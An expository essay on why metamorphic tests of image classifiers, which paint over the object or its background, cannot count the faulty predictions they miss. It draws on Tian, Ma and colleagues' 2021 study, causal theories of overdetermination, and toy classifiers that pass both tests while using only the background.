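# The false-negative problem in testing whether a model's prediction rests only on object-irrelevant features

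## A test for whether a classifier uses the object or its background

An image classifier is a program that names something in a picture. Developers usually judge a classifier by its accuracy, the share of test pictures it names correctly. Accuracy does not show how the program arrived at the name. Ducks in photographs mostly sit on water, so a classifier that has learned to answer "duck" whenever a picture contains enough water will often be right, but it will fail when the duck is on a lawn.

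Software researchers typically test for this fault by hiding the object or its surroundings, running the classifier again, and raising an alarm if the second answer does not fit the first. People can check the alarms by hand and count how many are justified, but nobody has a comparable way to count the faulty predictions that raised no alarm. These misses are called false negatives, and the difficulty of counting them is the false-negative problem. Tian, Ma and colleagues (2021) ran into it in *To What Extent Do DNN-based Image Classification Models Make Unreliable Inferences?*, where they applied a test to 21 classifiers. They reported how often the alarms were right but acknowledged that they had not measured how many cases the test missed.

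### What a correct label leaves open

Most classifiers today are deep neural networks (the "DNN" of that title), programs with millions of numbers that training adjusts until the outputs match a large collection of labelled pictures. For each new picture, the network computes a probability for each label. In single-label classification, the simplest setting, the probabilities add up to 1 and the label with the highest probability is the prediction. ImageNet, the best-known collection, has 1,000 labels, from "tiger shark" to "drilling platform". Tian and colleagues tested on a part of it that holds 50,000 pictures.

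Training rewards a network for predicting the right label, without specifying which part of the picture the label refers to. The network can therefore score well by using any information that correlates with the label, which researchers call a shortcut. In the running example of the survey *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024), a network meant to separate waterbirds from landbirds often learns to separate water from land. This correlation exists in nature, but others come from how the pictures were collected, as when all the waterbird photographs and none of the landbird photographs carry a photographer's signature. The survey also lists medical models that relied on hospital identifiers instead of signs of disease.

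Tian and colleagues call features object-relevant if they come from the object that the label names, and object-irrelevant if they come from anything else in the picture, mainly the background.

Current ImageNet classifiers rely more on the object than on the background, but they use both. In *How Far Is Too Far?*, Bersch, Tran and Roig (2026) removed the objects from ImageNet pictures, filled the holes with plausible scenery, and tested current networks on the results. Six representative models still picked the right label for 13.3% of these images on average, compared with 0.1% for random guessing among 1,000 labels. About a quarter of the wrong answers were among the 25 classes most similar to the missing object. When the researchers instead kept the object and replaced the background with black, white or noise, accuracy dropped by roughly 12 to 16 percentage points.

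Newer systems that answer questions about pictures in words behave similarly. In *Seeing without Looking*, Lan, Walter and colleagues (2026) blacked out an object's pixels and asked seven openly available models whether the object was in the picture. On one widely used benchmark, the models answered yes for 67% to 94% of the pictures, depending on the model, although the object's outline was still visible and may have helped them.

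Accuracy alone does not show whether a classifier uses the object or its background. *LeVLJEPA* (2026), a paper on a new way of training image models, therefore follows its accuracy figures with a separate experiment on swapped backgrounds. *Partition-Aware Unlearning for Removing Spurious Correlations in Large Vision-Language Models* (2026) criticizes existing evaluations because they often report one aggregate score without sorting predictions by the evidence behind them. Such sorting is difficult, since an average over thousands of pictures can show that backgrounds carry information and that models use it, but not whether a model based its "duck" label for a particular photograph on the duck.

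### Testing without a known answer

Software testers call what is missing here a test oracle, which is any procedure that decides whether a program's output is correct. Barr, Harman and colleagues, in *The Oracle Problem in Software Testing*, define the test oracle problem as the challenge of telling correct from incorrect behaviour for a given input. Often the oracle is just a list of expected answers, but many programs have no such list. Segura, Fraser and colleagues (2016), in *A Survey on Metamorphic Testing*, give the example of a program that computes sines. A tester with no other source for the value cannot tell whether −0.5365 is the right output for sin(12).

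Image classification has an oracle for the label, since people have recorded what each ImageNet picture shows, but no oracle for what the model based its label on.

*Metamorphic Testing* (Chen, Cheung and Yiu, 1998) proposes a way to test programs without an oracle, by building new tests from runs that appeared to succeed. One example is a program that runs a binary search on the sorted list 4, 6, 10, 15, 18, 25, 40. When asked for 25, the program correctly returns position 6. However, a bug makes it skip an entry after each step to the right, and this search did not need the skipped entry. Chen and colleagues then search for 25's neighbours, 18 and 40, and both searches fail, which exposes the bug that the first search could not reveal.

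Their method, metamorphic testing, replaces the question "is this output correct?" with "do these two outputs fit together?" The sine function shows how. For every number x,

sin(π + x) = −sin(x).

A tester who doesn't know the correct output for either input can run the program on x and on π + x, then check that the two results are equal and opposite. This rule is a metamorphic relation, which states how the output should change, or stay the same, when the input changes in a known way. The original input is called the source input, and the changed one is called the follow-up input. If the outputs break the rule by more than a rounding error, the program contains a fault.

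If they obey the rule, we learn much less, because the program may still be wrong. A program that computes cosines by mistake passes this check for every x, because cos(π + x) = −cos(x) as well. So does a program that always returns zero. Chen and colleagues noted the same asymmetry in the automatic output checkers of their time: an output that the checker rejects is definitely wrong, but one that it accepts may still be wrong. The false-negative problem for image classifiers is a more recent example of this asymmetry, and it is rather hard to solve.

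Metamorphic testing is now used well beyond arithmetic. The survey *Bidirectional Empowerment of Metamorphic Testing and Large Language Models* (2026) covers 93 studies that connect it with language models, and *Search-Based Metamorphic Testing of Vision-Language Models in Autonomous Underwater Robotic Software* (2026) applies it to image models for underwater robots, where labelled images are scarce and expensive. For networks that process images, *Unveiling Hidden DNN Defects with Decision-Based Metamorphic Testing* (2022) describes the usual relation, which requires the prediction to stay the same after a slight change that preserves the image's meaning. This relation tests whether predictions are stable, but it treats the image as a whole, so it cannot show whether a prediction depends on the object or its background.

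### The two relations

Tian and colleagues start from a correct prediction, because a wrong label may name something that is not in the picture, leaving no object to hide or keep. They divide the picture into an object region and a background region, paint over one region at a time to make follow-up images, run the classifier on these images, and compare the results with the original prediction.

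The division between object and background comes from annotations that already accompany the images. Tian and colleagues used bounding boxes for ImageNet and object masks for COCO, a dataset of everyday scenes with several labels per image, because those were the annotations available. A bounding box is a rectangle drawn around the object, so a box around a shark also includes some of the sea. A mask follows the object's outline.

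Two metamorphic relations then state what should happen.

- MR-1: after a plain colour has filled the object region, the classifier should return a different label, or the same label with less certainty.
- MR-2: after a plain colour has filled the background region, the classifier should return the same label.

MR-1 removes the mouse from a picture of a desk. A prediction that depends on the mouse should then change or become less confident. If the classifier still predicts "mouse" with at least as much confidence as before, it presumably did not rely on the mouse. MR-2 keeps the mouse and removes only the desk, and a prediction that depends on the mouse should then stay the same.

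"Certainty" has an exact meaning in MR-1. Write p_l for the probability of the predicted label l and p_j for the probability of any other label j. The certainty of the prediction is

C = min |p_l − p_j|, taken over all labels j other than l.

For a correct prediction, certainty is the gap between the highest probability and the second highest. Suppose a classifier gives "mouse" 0.70 and its next choice, "keyboard", 0.20, so the certainty is 0.50. After a black rectangle covers the mouse, the classifier gives "mouse" 0.80 and "keyboard" 0.10. The label is the same and the certainty has risen to 0.70, so the prediction violates MR-1. If the new probabilities were 0.60 and 0.25 instead, the certainty would fall to 0.35 and the prediction would satisfy MR-1, even though the classifier would still label the picture "mouse" with the mouse covered. Any fall in certainty, however small, is enough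 to satisfy MR-1. MR-2 compares only the labels.

The test needs a variant for COCO because the classifier returns every label whose probability exceeds a threshold, and the probabilities need not add up to 1. The object region becomes the union of all labelled objects. Each label's certainty is |2p − 1|, which measures how far its probability p is from 0.5, and "less certainty" means lower certainty for every label in the set.

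Tian and colleagues used plain colours because a flat colour adds little information of its own. They also tried a program that fills a hole in a picture with invented scenery, but it left traces of the object behind and took about 15 seconds per picture. If they had pasted in another object and the label had changed, nobody could have told whether the old object's absence or the new object's presence had changed it. A classifier might still react to a particular colour, such as black, so they made three versions of each follow-up image, in black, mid-grey and white. The test flags a prediction under MR-1 only if at least two of the three images violate MR-1, and it applies the same rule to MR-2. Each prediction therefore requires six follow-up images. A rerun with fifteen colours gave mostly the same verdicts.

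Tian and colleagues call the predictions that their test flags "unreliable". "Flagged" is a safer word, because "unreliable" suggests that all the other predictions are reliable, which nobody has checked. The group's earlier preprint, *Testing Deep Learning Models for Image Analysis Using Object-Relevant Metamorphic Relations* (Tian, Ma and colleagues, 2019), numbers the two relations in the opposite order and combines the results into a graded score, so its figures are not directly comparable with those from 2021.

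### What the test flagged

The largest experiment tested 18 ready-made ImageNet classifiers with accuracies from about 70% to 83%. Of each model's correct predictions, 0.63% to 2.00% violated MR-1 (a few hundred predictions) and 8.79% to 18.83% violated MR-2 (several thousand). Three COCO classifiers had higher rates, 4.71% to 5.49% for MR-1 and 24.38% to 34.91% for MR-2. These rates are only loosely comparable with the ImageNet ones because a COCO prediction counts as correct only if the whole set of labels is right, and it violates MR-2 if any label in the set changes.

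The two relations rank the models in nearly opposite orders. MobileNet, the least accurate of the 18, had the lowest rate of MR-1 violations and the highest rate of MR-2 violations, while the reverse was true of NASNetLarge, the most accurate. Across all 18 models, the correlation between accuracy and violation rate was 0.70 for MR-1 and −0.90 for MR-2. A developer who wanted the model least dependent on backgrounds would choose MobileNet based on MR-1 but NASNetLarge based on MR-2.

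The overlap between the relations is also small. For NASNetLarge, the test flagged 826 predictions under MR-1 and 3,634 under MR-2, but only 383 under both. That leaves 3,251 predictions flagged only under MR-2 and 443 flagged only under MR-1. Each relation would be missing many cases if both detected the same fault and most of the flags were right, but they may detect different faults. A violation of MR-1 suggests that the label does not require the object, while a violation of MR-2 suggests that it requires the background, and a prediction can easily require both.

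Pictures with small objects led to more flags than pictures with large ones, and Tian and colleagues suspect that networks rely more on the background when the object fills little of the frame. The pictures that led to flags also varied between models. Of all the pictures that led to an MR-2 flag for at least one of the 18 models, 31.8% did so for only one model, and for MR-1 the share was 43.7%. Fewer than 2.7% led to flags for all 18. Tian and colleagues take this as a sign that the fault lies in the models rather than the pictures, which seems a reasonable explanation for most of the flags. When they trained two networks from scratch, the share of MR-2 violations fell steeply at first, then levelled off along with accuracy while still far from zero.

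### Counting alarms and misses

A flag can be wrong because MR-1 and MR-2 are expectations about how a sensible classifier should behave, not theorems like the sine rule, and because they depend on annotations that may contain errors. Two graduate students therefore checked a random sample of the flagged predictions from three of the ImageNet models. They judged only whether the colour had really covered the object or left it intact, not what the network had used. By that standard, 419 of 654 MR-1 flags (64.1%) and 1,030 of 1,069 MR-2 flags (96.4%) were justified. For one COCO model, the figures were 78.2% and 86.5%.

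Most of the unjustified MR-1 flags arose because ImageNet's annotators had sometimes drawn a box around only one of several objects in a picture. In a picture of a sweet shop, for example, the black rectangle covered one heap of sweets but left others visible, so the label "confectionery" was still correct and the flag was unjustified. MR-2 avoids this problem because one surviving object is enough to justify the label. A success rate of about 64% is not unusual for metamorphic testing. *Metamorphic Testing of Large Language Models for Natural Language Processing* (2025) manually analysed 937 violations by language models and found that about 60% pointed to real faults.

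These percentages measure precision, which is one of several ways to describe a test's errors. The others are easiest to define with a table of invented numbers, in which a test examines 1,000 correct predictions and 120 of them have the fault it is meant to find.

| | Has the fault | Does not have the fault |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 96 (true positives) | 4 (false positives) |
| Unflagged | 24 (false negatives) | 876 (true negatives) |

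A false positive is a prediction that the test flags although it lacks the fault. A false negative is a faulty prediction that the test does not flag. Precision is the share of flagged predictions that have the fault, here 96 out of 100, or 96%. Sensitivity, also called recall, is the share of faulty predictions that the test flags, here 96 out of 120, or 80%. The false-negative rate is the remaining 20%. Specificity is the share of sound predictions that the test does not flag, here 876 out of 880, or 99.5%.

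Precision depends only on the upper row. If 384 of the 900 unflagged predictions had the fault instead of 24, precision would still be 96% and specificity would barely change, but the test would catch only 96 of the 480 faulty predictions. Its sensitivity would fall from 80% to 20%, and checking more of the flagged predictions would not reveal the drop.

Tian and colleagues drew the whole sample for their manual check from the upper row. They acknowledge in their discussion of limitations that they evaluated true and false positives but not false negatives, which they define as predictions that rest on object-irrelevant features but that their approach does not detect. They leave evaluating false negatives to future work and give two reasons why it is difficult.

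One difficulty is knowing whether a prediction rests completely on object-irrelevant features. A person can look at a follow-up image and see whether the black rectangle covers the bird, but can't tell by looking at the original picture what the network used. Tian and colleagues regard this as an outstanding challenge for the whole field of deep learning. They write here of predictions that rest "completely" on irrelevant features, but elsewhere in the paper a flag means that a prediction rests "mainly" on them. The number of false negatives will depend on which definition a tester uses.

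The other reason is that painting over a region removes some features and adds new ones, such as the edges of the rectangle and the block of flat colour, so it is hard to know whether these side effects caused a change in certainty. In the mouse example, certainty fell from 0.50 to 0.35 after a black rectangle covered the mouse, and the prediction satisfied MR-1. The fall may have come from removing the mouse, but it may equally have come from adding the rectangle, in which case the original prediction could have rested on the desk.

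## What it means for a prediction to rest only on certain features

A prediction that rests "mainly" on irrelevant features has a different fault from one that rests "completely" on them. Tian and colleagues also use a third standard in their introduction, where they call a prediction reliable if it rests "mostly" on object-relevant features.

Suppose a classifier correctly labels a photograph of a duck on a pond "duck". The prediction may rest only on the pond, only on the duck, or partly on each. A classifier that outputs "duck" only when an image contains both a duck and water does use the duck, but it will fail on a photograph of a duck on a lawn with no water in view. Even a test that detected every prediction based only on the background would therefore not show that the remaining predictions rest only on the object.

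Saying that a prediction rests "mostly" on certain features requires a measure of degree, which Tian and colleagues do not define. Suppose a classifier gives "duck" a probability of 0.9 for the full photograph, 0.8 for the pond without the duck, 0.6 for the duck without the pond, and 0.1 for a blank picture. Removing the duck from the full photograph lowers the probability by 0.1 and removing the pond lowers it by 0.3, so by this measure the duck accounts for a quarter of the effect. Adding the duck to the blank picture raises the probability by 0.5 and adding the pond raises it by 0.7, so by this second measure the duck's share is about 42%. By either measure, the prediction rests mostly on the pond. It still satisfies both metamorphic relations, because removing the duck slightly lowers the classifier's certainty and removing the pond leaves the label unchanged. This is a false negative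 if resting mostly on the background counts as a fault, but not if only resting completely on it does.

### Necessary and sufficient features

Let f(o, b) be the classifier's answer, where o is 1 if the object is present and 0 if it has been removed, and b is defined the same way for the background. The answer is 1 for "duck" and 0 for any other label, so the original prediction is f(1, 1) = 1.

- The object is necessary for the prediction if f(0, 1) = 0, meaning that the label changes when the object goes and the background stays.
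- The object is sufficient for the prediction if f(1, 0) = 1, meaning that the label survives when the object stays and the background goes.

The same definitions apply to the background with the roles exchanged. Since the picture has only two parts, keeping one is the same as removing the other, so each experiment tests whether one part is sufficient and whether the other is necessary. If the label stays the same when the background is removed, the object is sufficient and the background is not necessary. "Sufficient" here means only that the label stayed the same under one replacement, such as a plain grey background. A stronger version requires the label to stay the same for every background within a stated range, and showing this takes a formal proof.

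A prediction relies on a feature if the feature plays a part in producing it. The feature need not be necessary, since something else might have produced the same prediction in its absence, nor sufficient, since it might have needed other features. More exactly, the prediction relies on the object if, in at least one state of the background (present or removed), the classifier answers "duck" with the object and something else without it. In symbols, f(1, b) = 1 and f(0, b) = 0 for at least one of b = 0 and b = 1. Reliance on the background is defined the same way with the roles exchanged. A prediction rests only on the background if it relies on the background and not on the object.

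### Four classifiers and one photograph

Four toy classifiers illustrate these definitions. The first outputs "duck" whenever the object is present (f = O), the second whenever the background is present (f = B), the third whenever at least one of them is present (f = O or B), and the fourth only when both are present (f = O and B). All four label the original photograph correctly.

| Classifier | Object removed | Background removed | Relies on | Violates |
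|---|---|---|---|---|
| f = O | not duck | duck | object | neither relation |
| f = B | duck | not duck | background | MR-1 and MR-2 |
| f = O or B | duck | duck | both | MR-1 |
| f = O and B | not duck | not duck | both | MR-2 |

The four rows differ, so two removals are enough to tell the classifiers apart. The list is also complete if we assume that the classifier answers "duck" for the full photograph and not for a blank one, because only f(1, 0) and f(0, 1) are then unknown, and two binary values have four combinations.

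The assumption about the blank picture is needed because a classifier that answers "duck" to everything gives the same results in both removals as f = O or B, although it uses neither the duck nor the pond. A third follow-up image, with both parts removed, would expose it. The argument also requires that removing a region deletes everything it contributed and adds nothing new, which painting over pixels does not achieve. Finally, the picture must divide cleanly into object and background. A duck's reflection in the water contains information from the duck but lies in the region that Tian and colleagues treat as background.

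The table also shows the problem with reading each relation as a test of whether a prediction "is based on" the object. Tian and colleagues take a violation of MR-1 to indicate that the prediction is not based on the object, and conformity with MR-2 to imply that it is. These readings contradict each other for f = O or B, and again for f = O and B, where the prediction satisfies MR-1 but violates MR-2. The contradiction disappears if we treat MR-1 as testing whether the object is necessary and MR-2 as testing whether it is sufficient.

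The predictions a tester should flag then depend on what counts as a fault. Under a narrow standard, the fault is resting only on the background, and the tester should flag predictions that violate both relations, since only f = B does so. Under a broad standard, the fault is any reliance on the background, and the tester should flag predictions that violate at least one relation. A tester who uses MR-1 alone will catch f = B under either standard, but will wrongly flag f = O or B under the narrow one and miss f = O and B under the broad one. Tian and colleagues call a prediction unreliable if it violates either relation, which fits the broad standard, but their definition of a false negative fits the narrow one.

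MR-1 flagged 826 of NASNetLarge's predictions and 222 of MobileNet's. Of these, 443 and 27 respectively were flagged only under MR-1, which fits the pattern f = O or B. Roughly two thirds of the gap between the models' MR-1 counts therefore comes from predictions for which the object alone was also enough. NASNetLarge, the most accurate model, may have more MR-1 flags partly because it can recognize things from either the object or the background. The exact numbers should be given little weight, however, because a second object left visible in the picture, the main reason for unjustified MR-1 flags, can produce the same pattern.

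### When either cause would have been enough

A prediction is overdetermined if the object alone and the background alone would each have been enough for it, as with f = O or B. Removing only the duck does not change the prediction, and neither does removing only the pond. Someone who tests each part separately will therefore conclude that the prediction relies on neither, even though removing both changes it.

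Philosophers have struggled with the same puzzle for decades. Under what lawyers call the but-for test, A caused B if B would not have happened but for A. David Lewis's 1973 theory made this idea precise. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Counterfactual Theories of Causation* (2001), Lewis held that this kind of dependence is sufficient for causation but not necessary. He set symmetric overdetermination aside because he thought people have no clear judgement about it.

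In *Causes and Explanations*, Halpern and Pearl (2005) give an example in which two arsonists drop lit matches in a dry forest. In one version either match would burn the forest down, and in the other it takes both. Halpern and Pearl relax the but-for test by applying it under a contingency, which is a change to some other part of the story. In the first version, if the second arsonist had not dropped a match, the fire would have depended on the first match, so the first match is a cause. By the same reasoning, so is the second. Each match is also a cause in the other version, because the fire needs both. Without further limits, almost anything would count as a cause, so they also require that the effect still occur under the contingency as long as the candidate cause is present. The definition of reliance above applies their idea to a picture with two parts.

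Other accounts identify the causes differently. *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality* (Halpern 2015) lets us hold other facts fixed as they actually were but not change them. When either match would have been enough, we therefore can't test one by supposing the other absent, so only the pair is a cause and each match is part of it. When both were needed, each match is a cause. *What caused what?* (2017) proposes a quantitative measure that gives nearly the reverse result. The pair is the cause when both were needed, and when either was enough, the cause is one match or the other, with no fact about which.

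In *Overdetermining Causes*, Schaffer (2003) argues that each overdetermining cause is individually a cause. If two vandals' rocks hit a window at the same moment, neither vandal can plead innocence on the grounds that the other rock would have broken it anyway. Knowing about one rock is also enough to predict and explain the broken window. I think the argument carries over to the classifier, since anyone who knows that the picture contains a pond can predict the answer "duck" without knowing whether a duck is there. Saying that the prediction does not rely on the pond would hide information a developer needs, because this classifier will also answer "duck" for pictures of empty ponds.

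Part of the disagreement may be about words. *Making a Contribution and Making a Difference* traces several puzzles about causation, including overdetermination, to a confusion between the two notions in its title. A necessary feature makes a difference to the prediction, but reliance is closer to making a contribution, which is why the but-for test can miss it.

Overdetermination need not be rare, because it doesn't always require a coincidence like two rocks hitting a window at the same instant. Schaffer points out that something can tie the causes together, and borrows an example from the philosopher J. L. Mackie in which a sledgehammer flattens a chestnut although half the hammerhead would have been enough. It is also no coincidence that ducks and ponds appear together in photographs, and a network trained on thousands of such photographs has had many chances to learn both clues.

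It is less certain whether networks contain redundant causes of this kind. *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects* (Mueller, 2024) examines the problem in language models, where researchers switch off one component at a time to see which ones matter. Redundancy is common in these models, so this method probably misses many components that matter. However, Mueller also notes that causes in a network usually add up, in which case removing either one produces a measurable drop. At the time, nobody had yet demonstrated true simultaneous overdetermination in a large language model, according to the paper.

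Even when a model adds up the contributions of its features, removing them one at a time can hide their importance, because the output can saturate. For example, a classifier might start from a score of −4, add 8 for a duck and 8 for a pond, and convert the total s into a probability with the S-shaped function 1/(1 + e^(−s)). The full photograph scores 12, for a probability above 0.9999. With either part removed, the score is 4 and the probability is still 0.982. With both removed, the probability is 0.018. Removing one part lowers the probability by less than two percentage points, so a researcher who ignores effects that small would conclude that neither part matters, although together they account for nearly the whole prediction.

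Mueller recommends switching components on as well as off. For a picture, this means starting from a blank image and adding the duck or the pond alone. If f = O or B, removing parts one at a time reveals no reliance on either, while adding them one at a time reveals reliance on both. If f = O and B, only removal reveals the reliance. Two regions need only four images to cover every combination, but a picture cut into 20 patches needs 2^20, or about a million. Mueller therefore considers it infeasible to test all combinations of a network's components and suggests searches that build up a set step by step.

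Some backup causes never come into play, which philosophers call preemption. In Halpern's example, Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle. Suzy's rock arrives first and breaks it, but Billy's would have broken it if she had missed. If we record only who threw and whether the bottle broke, the case looks identical to overdetermination, so Halpern separates them by adding variables for whose rock hit. A classifier could work the same way, checking for a duck first and using the pond only if it finds none. It would give the same four answers as f = O or B, but the pond would play no part in its prediction for our photograph. Tests that only alter the picture and read the label cannot distinguish the two, and the definition of reliance above counts the prediction as relying on the unused backup too. Something similar occurs inside language models, where Mueller cites "backup heads", components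 that take over when researchers disable another one.

### Is the background legitimate evidence?

Relying on the background may be reasonable. People do it too, taking the same small dark shape for a duck on a pond and a pigeon on a roof. Suppose that a blurred shape is twice as likely to come from a duck as from a pigeon, that ducks appear on water nine times as often as pigeons do, and that photographs of the two birds are equally common. The shape alone makes the odds 2 to 1 in favour of a duck, a probability of 67%. If the two clues are independent for each kind of bird, the water raises the odds to 18 to 1, or about 95%, so a classifier that ignored the water would lose useful evidence.

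This argument is particularly persuasive for the small objects that led to so many of Tian and colleagues' flags, such as balls photographed among players and sports facilities. If a ball is only a few pixels wide, the court may be the best available evidence of which sport it belongs to.

Under the opposing view, only features with a stable causal link to the label are acceptable. In the waterbird example of *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders*, the bird's characteristics determine both where it lives and whether it is a waterbird. Habitat and label are therefore correlated although neither causes the other, and carrying a duck onto a lawn changes the background without changing the bird. The odds in the pigeon example are unstable for the same reason. In a city where pigeons are on the water as often as ducks, the water gives no information about the label and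 the correct probability is 67% again, but a classifier trained elsewhere will still output 95%.

Rubio, Bello and colleagues (2026), in *An Intervention-Based Framework for Shortcut Diagnosis in Spoofing Countermeasures*, put this view into a formula for programs that detect faked speech. They distinguish the traces that speech synthesis necessarily leaves in a recording (Z) from accidents of a particular production process, such as unusual pauses (C_d), and from effects of the channel, such as telephone compression (C_i). The ideal detector forms an internal representation Ẑ for which

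Ẑ ⫫ (C_d, C_i) | Z.

The condition is that once we know the necessary traces, the representation carries no further information about the accidents or the channel. Breaking this condition can cause poor performance on new data, but it doesn't always. A detector that relies on pauses will keep scoring well as long as pauses separate real speech from fake. They did in one benchmark that Rubio and colleagues examined, but they barely did in a later one whose designers had trimmed the pauses. Poor performance may also have other causes, since a noisy telephone line degrades almost any detector.

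By this standard, f = B, f = (O or B), and f = (O and B) all have the fault. Someone who accepts context as evidence would object mainly to f = B, and perhaps to f = (O and B) because it does not recognize a duck on a lawn.

Tian and colleagues found some evidence that relying on context is a problem. In a separate experiment they applied the test to wrong predictions as well as right ones, using all the annotated objects when the predicted label was not in the picture. Across the 18 ImageNet models, predictions that violated MR-2, meaning they did not hold when the background was removed, were correct only 41% to 49% of the time, compared with 82% to 88% for the rest. This does not prove that the background caused the errors, because a small or blurred object makes a picture hard to classify and also leaves the network little besides the background to use.

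The causal view also has a difficulty, because the task decides what the label means. *Navigating Shortcuts* notes that if we wanted to sort birds by habitat, the background would be the relevant feature and the bird's appearance the spurious one. A feature also isn't necessarily the right one just because it is on the object. Buckner (2020), in *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction*, discusses experiments in which networks learned from patterns that people cannot perceive and then classified ordinary photographs well. Buckner asks whether such patterns are real properties of the things photographed or artifacts, like lens flare, that happen to help with prediction, and doubts that being unrecognizable to humans is enough to disqualify them. A prediction that rests on an imperceptible pattern in a duck's feathers relies only on object-relevant features and would satisfy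 both metamorphic relations, but that does not settle whether it is a good prediction.

When counting misses, it seems best to separate whether a prediction relies on the pond from whether that reliance is a fault. The first question is about the classifier, and its answer doesn't depend on whether we think ponds are good evidence. The second depends on the task and on where people will use the classifier. A tester has to settle the second question before a false-negative rate means anything, because the answer determines whether predictions that use both the duck and the pond count as cases the test should catch.

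### One prediction or the whole model

A claim that a model relies on certain features can be about a single prediction or about the model in general. Halpern draws the corresponding distinction for causes. "Smoking causes lung cancer" is a general claim, while "David's smoking caused his cancer last year" is about one event. Halpern and Pearl add that the general question is forward-looking, about what could bring about a change, while the particular question is about what already did. Many of the difficulties with overdetermination arise only for the particular question.

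The classifier f = O or B is sensitive to both ducks and ponds in general, but its prediction for a duck on a lawn rests only on the duck. Its mistaken prediction for an empty pond rests only on the pond. Its prediction for a duck on a pond is overdetermined, because either feature would be enough to produce it. A developer who knew the classifier's complete rule would therefore still need to look at the photograph to know what a given prediction rested on.

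Conversely, we can infer little about how the model treats the next photograph from one prediction that rests only on the duck. Real networks vary from picture to picture in more complicated ways than the toy classifiers do, and an average can conceal this. Suppose that accuracy falls from 80% to 65% when researchers remove the backgrounds. The background may have been necessary for 15% of the predictions and irrelevant to the others. Or it may have been necessary for 20%, while removing a misleading background corrected another 5%. The average also doesn't show how many of the remaining predictions were overdetermined, since those keep their labels without the background.

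## How a prediction based on the background can pass

The toy classifier that used only the background (f = B) violated both relations. That result depended on each removal deleting everything the region contributed and adding nothing new. The real test paints flat colour over an annotated region, and its rules count tiny changes and split votes in the prediction's favour. A classifier that does not use the object can therefore satisfy both MR-1 and MR-2.

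### A shark classifier that uses only water

Tian and colleagues illustrate bounding boxes with a photograph of a tiger shark. Suppose the shark fills 20% of such a picture and blue water fills the other 80%. The box around the shark covers 30% of the picture, made up of the shark's 20% and another 10% that is water. Suppose also that a classifier ignores the shark and answers "tiger shark" whenever water fills more than 5% of the picture, with a certainty equal to the water's share. It does not count black, grey or white as water.

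| Image | Water left | Label | Certainty | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 80% | tiger shark | 0.80 | |
| Box filled | 70% | tiger shark | 0.70 | satisfies MR-1 |
| Only the box kept | 10% | tiger shark | 0.10 | satisfies MR-2 |
| Exact outline filled | 80% | tiger shark | 0.80 | violates MR-1 |
| Only the exact outline kept | 0% | another label | | violates MR-2 |

Filling the box lowers the certainty by 0.10. Under MR-1, this fall counts as a sign that the classifier used the shark, but it came entirely from covering the water in the corners of the box. Keeping only the box leaves those corners visible, and they are enough for the label. The drop in certainty from 0.80 to 0.10 makes no difference because MR-2 compares only labels. All three colours give the same results. The prediction rests completely on the background, so it is a false negative even under the narrow standard.

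Tian and colleagues acknowledge that a box can include some background but point out that most of the box belongs to the object. Here, two thirds of the box is shark, but the remaining third may well be enough for the classifier, since a small sample can be enough to recognize water, grass or sky. If the box held only 2 points of water, MR-2 would detect the classifier's reliance on water, but MR-1 would still miss it, because losing any water lowers the certainty.

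An exact outline prevents this but leaves the object's silhouette in the picture. Tian and colleagues suspect that the silhouette could cause unjustified MR-1 flags on COCO, and suggest adding random padding around the outline to destroy the shape. But the padding would also cover some water, so the shark classifier would satisfy MR-1 again.

### How far certainty has to fall

If certainty is 0.90 for the full picture and 0.89 with the object removed, the prediction satisfies MR-1, although almost 99% of the certainty remains. If the drop of 0.01 came from removing the object, the prediction relies on the object a little, and it is a false negative only for a tester who wants to catch predictions that rest mainly on the background. If the drop came from removing background inside the box, or from the patch of colour, the prediction may rest entirely on the background.

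Requiring a minimum fall would make MR-1 stricter. Tian and colleagues' general formula allows one, but they set the threshold so that any fall is enough. They explain that it is hard to measure how much of an object an alteration destroys, and that different degrees of destruction would need different thresholds. Requiring a fall of at least 0.20 would catch the shark classifier, but it would also flag more overdetermined predictions, for which the shark alone would have been enough.

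The group's 2019 preprint was stricter on this point. There, Tian and colleagues scored each removal of the object with the product

[max(0, p − p′) / p] × [max(0, 1/j − 1/j′)],

where p and j are the probability and rank of the correct label before the removal, and p′ and j′ are the same quantities afterwards. If the label stays in first place, the second factor is 1 − 1 = 0 and the whole score is zero, however far the probability has fallen. A score of zero is the worst possible result for that removal. The 2021 rules turn the same outcome into a pass as long as certainty has fallen slightly.

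### One colour out of three

The two-out-of-three vote guards against odd reactions to a single colour, but it also discards failures that only one colour can reveal.

A hypothetical classifier measures only average brightness, from 0 for black to 1 for white. It answers "polar bear" above 0.4, and its certainty rises with brightness. In one photograph, a bear fills 20% of the frame and snow fills the rest, both with a brightness of 0.9. Filling the bear's outline with white raises the average to 0.92, which violates MR-1, but grey lowers it to 0.82 and black to 0.72. Keeping the bear and replacing the snow gives an average of 0.98 with white, 0.58 with grey and 0.18 with black, so only black violates MR-2. The prediction satisfies each relation by two votes to one, although four fifths of the photograph's brightness comes from the snow.

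Adding colours does not necessarily help, because the majority rule still applies. Suppose a faulty prediction has a 40% chance of violating a relation under any one colour, independently of the others. The chance that a majority of colours show a violation is then 35% with three colours but only 21% with fifteen. If the chance per colour is 70%, the figures are 78% and 95%. More colours therefore raise the detection rate if the chance per colour is above 50% and lower it if the chance is below 50%. With three colours and a 40% chance per colour, a rule that a single violation is enough would catch 78% of the faulty predictions, but it would also cause more false alarms.

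Tian and colleagues compared 3 colours with 15 on one network, VGG16. The larger set adds colours such as red, lime, navy and fuchsia to the original black, grey and white. With the larger set, the test flags a prediction when there are at least eight violations.

| Verdict | MR-1 | MR-2 |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged with both sets | 169 | 5,145 |
| Flagged only with 15 colours | 52 | 1,467 |
| Flagged only with 3 colours | 63 | 249 |
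| Flagged with neither | 35,323 | 28,773 |

They conclude that three colours are sufficient. Their evidence is a chi-squared test, which rejects the hypothesis that the two verdicts are unrelated, and Cramér's V, a measure of association that runs from 0 to 1 and comes to 0.743 for MR-1 and 0.835 for MR-2. The chi-squared result is no surprise, since the 15 colours include the original 3. The association is strong, but it does not answer the question about missed cases. Of the 221 predictions that 15 colours flag under MR-1, 3 colours miss 52, or 24%. Under MR-2 they miss 1,467 of 6,612, or 22%. (The main experiment flagged 259 of VGG16's predictions under MR-1, but only 232 appear in this comparison. If 15 colours had flagged all 27 of the others, the share missed would be 21%.)

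The word "sufficient" therefore seems too strong for anyone who cares about misses, unless the saved computation is worth losing more than a fifth of the flags.
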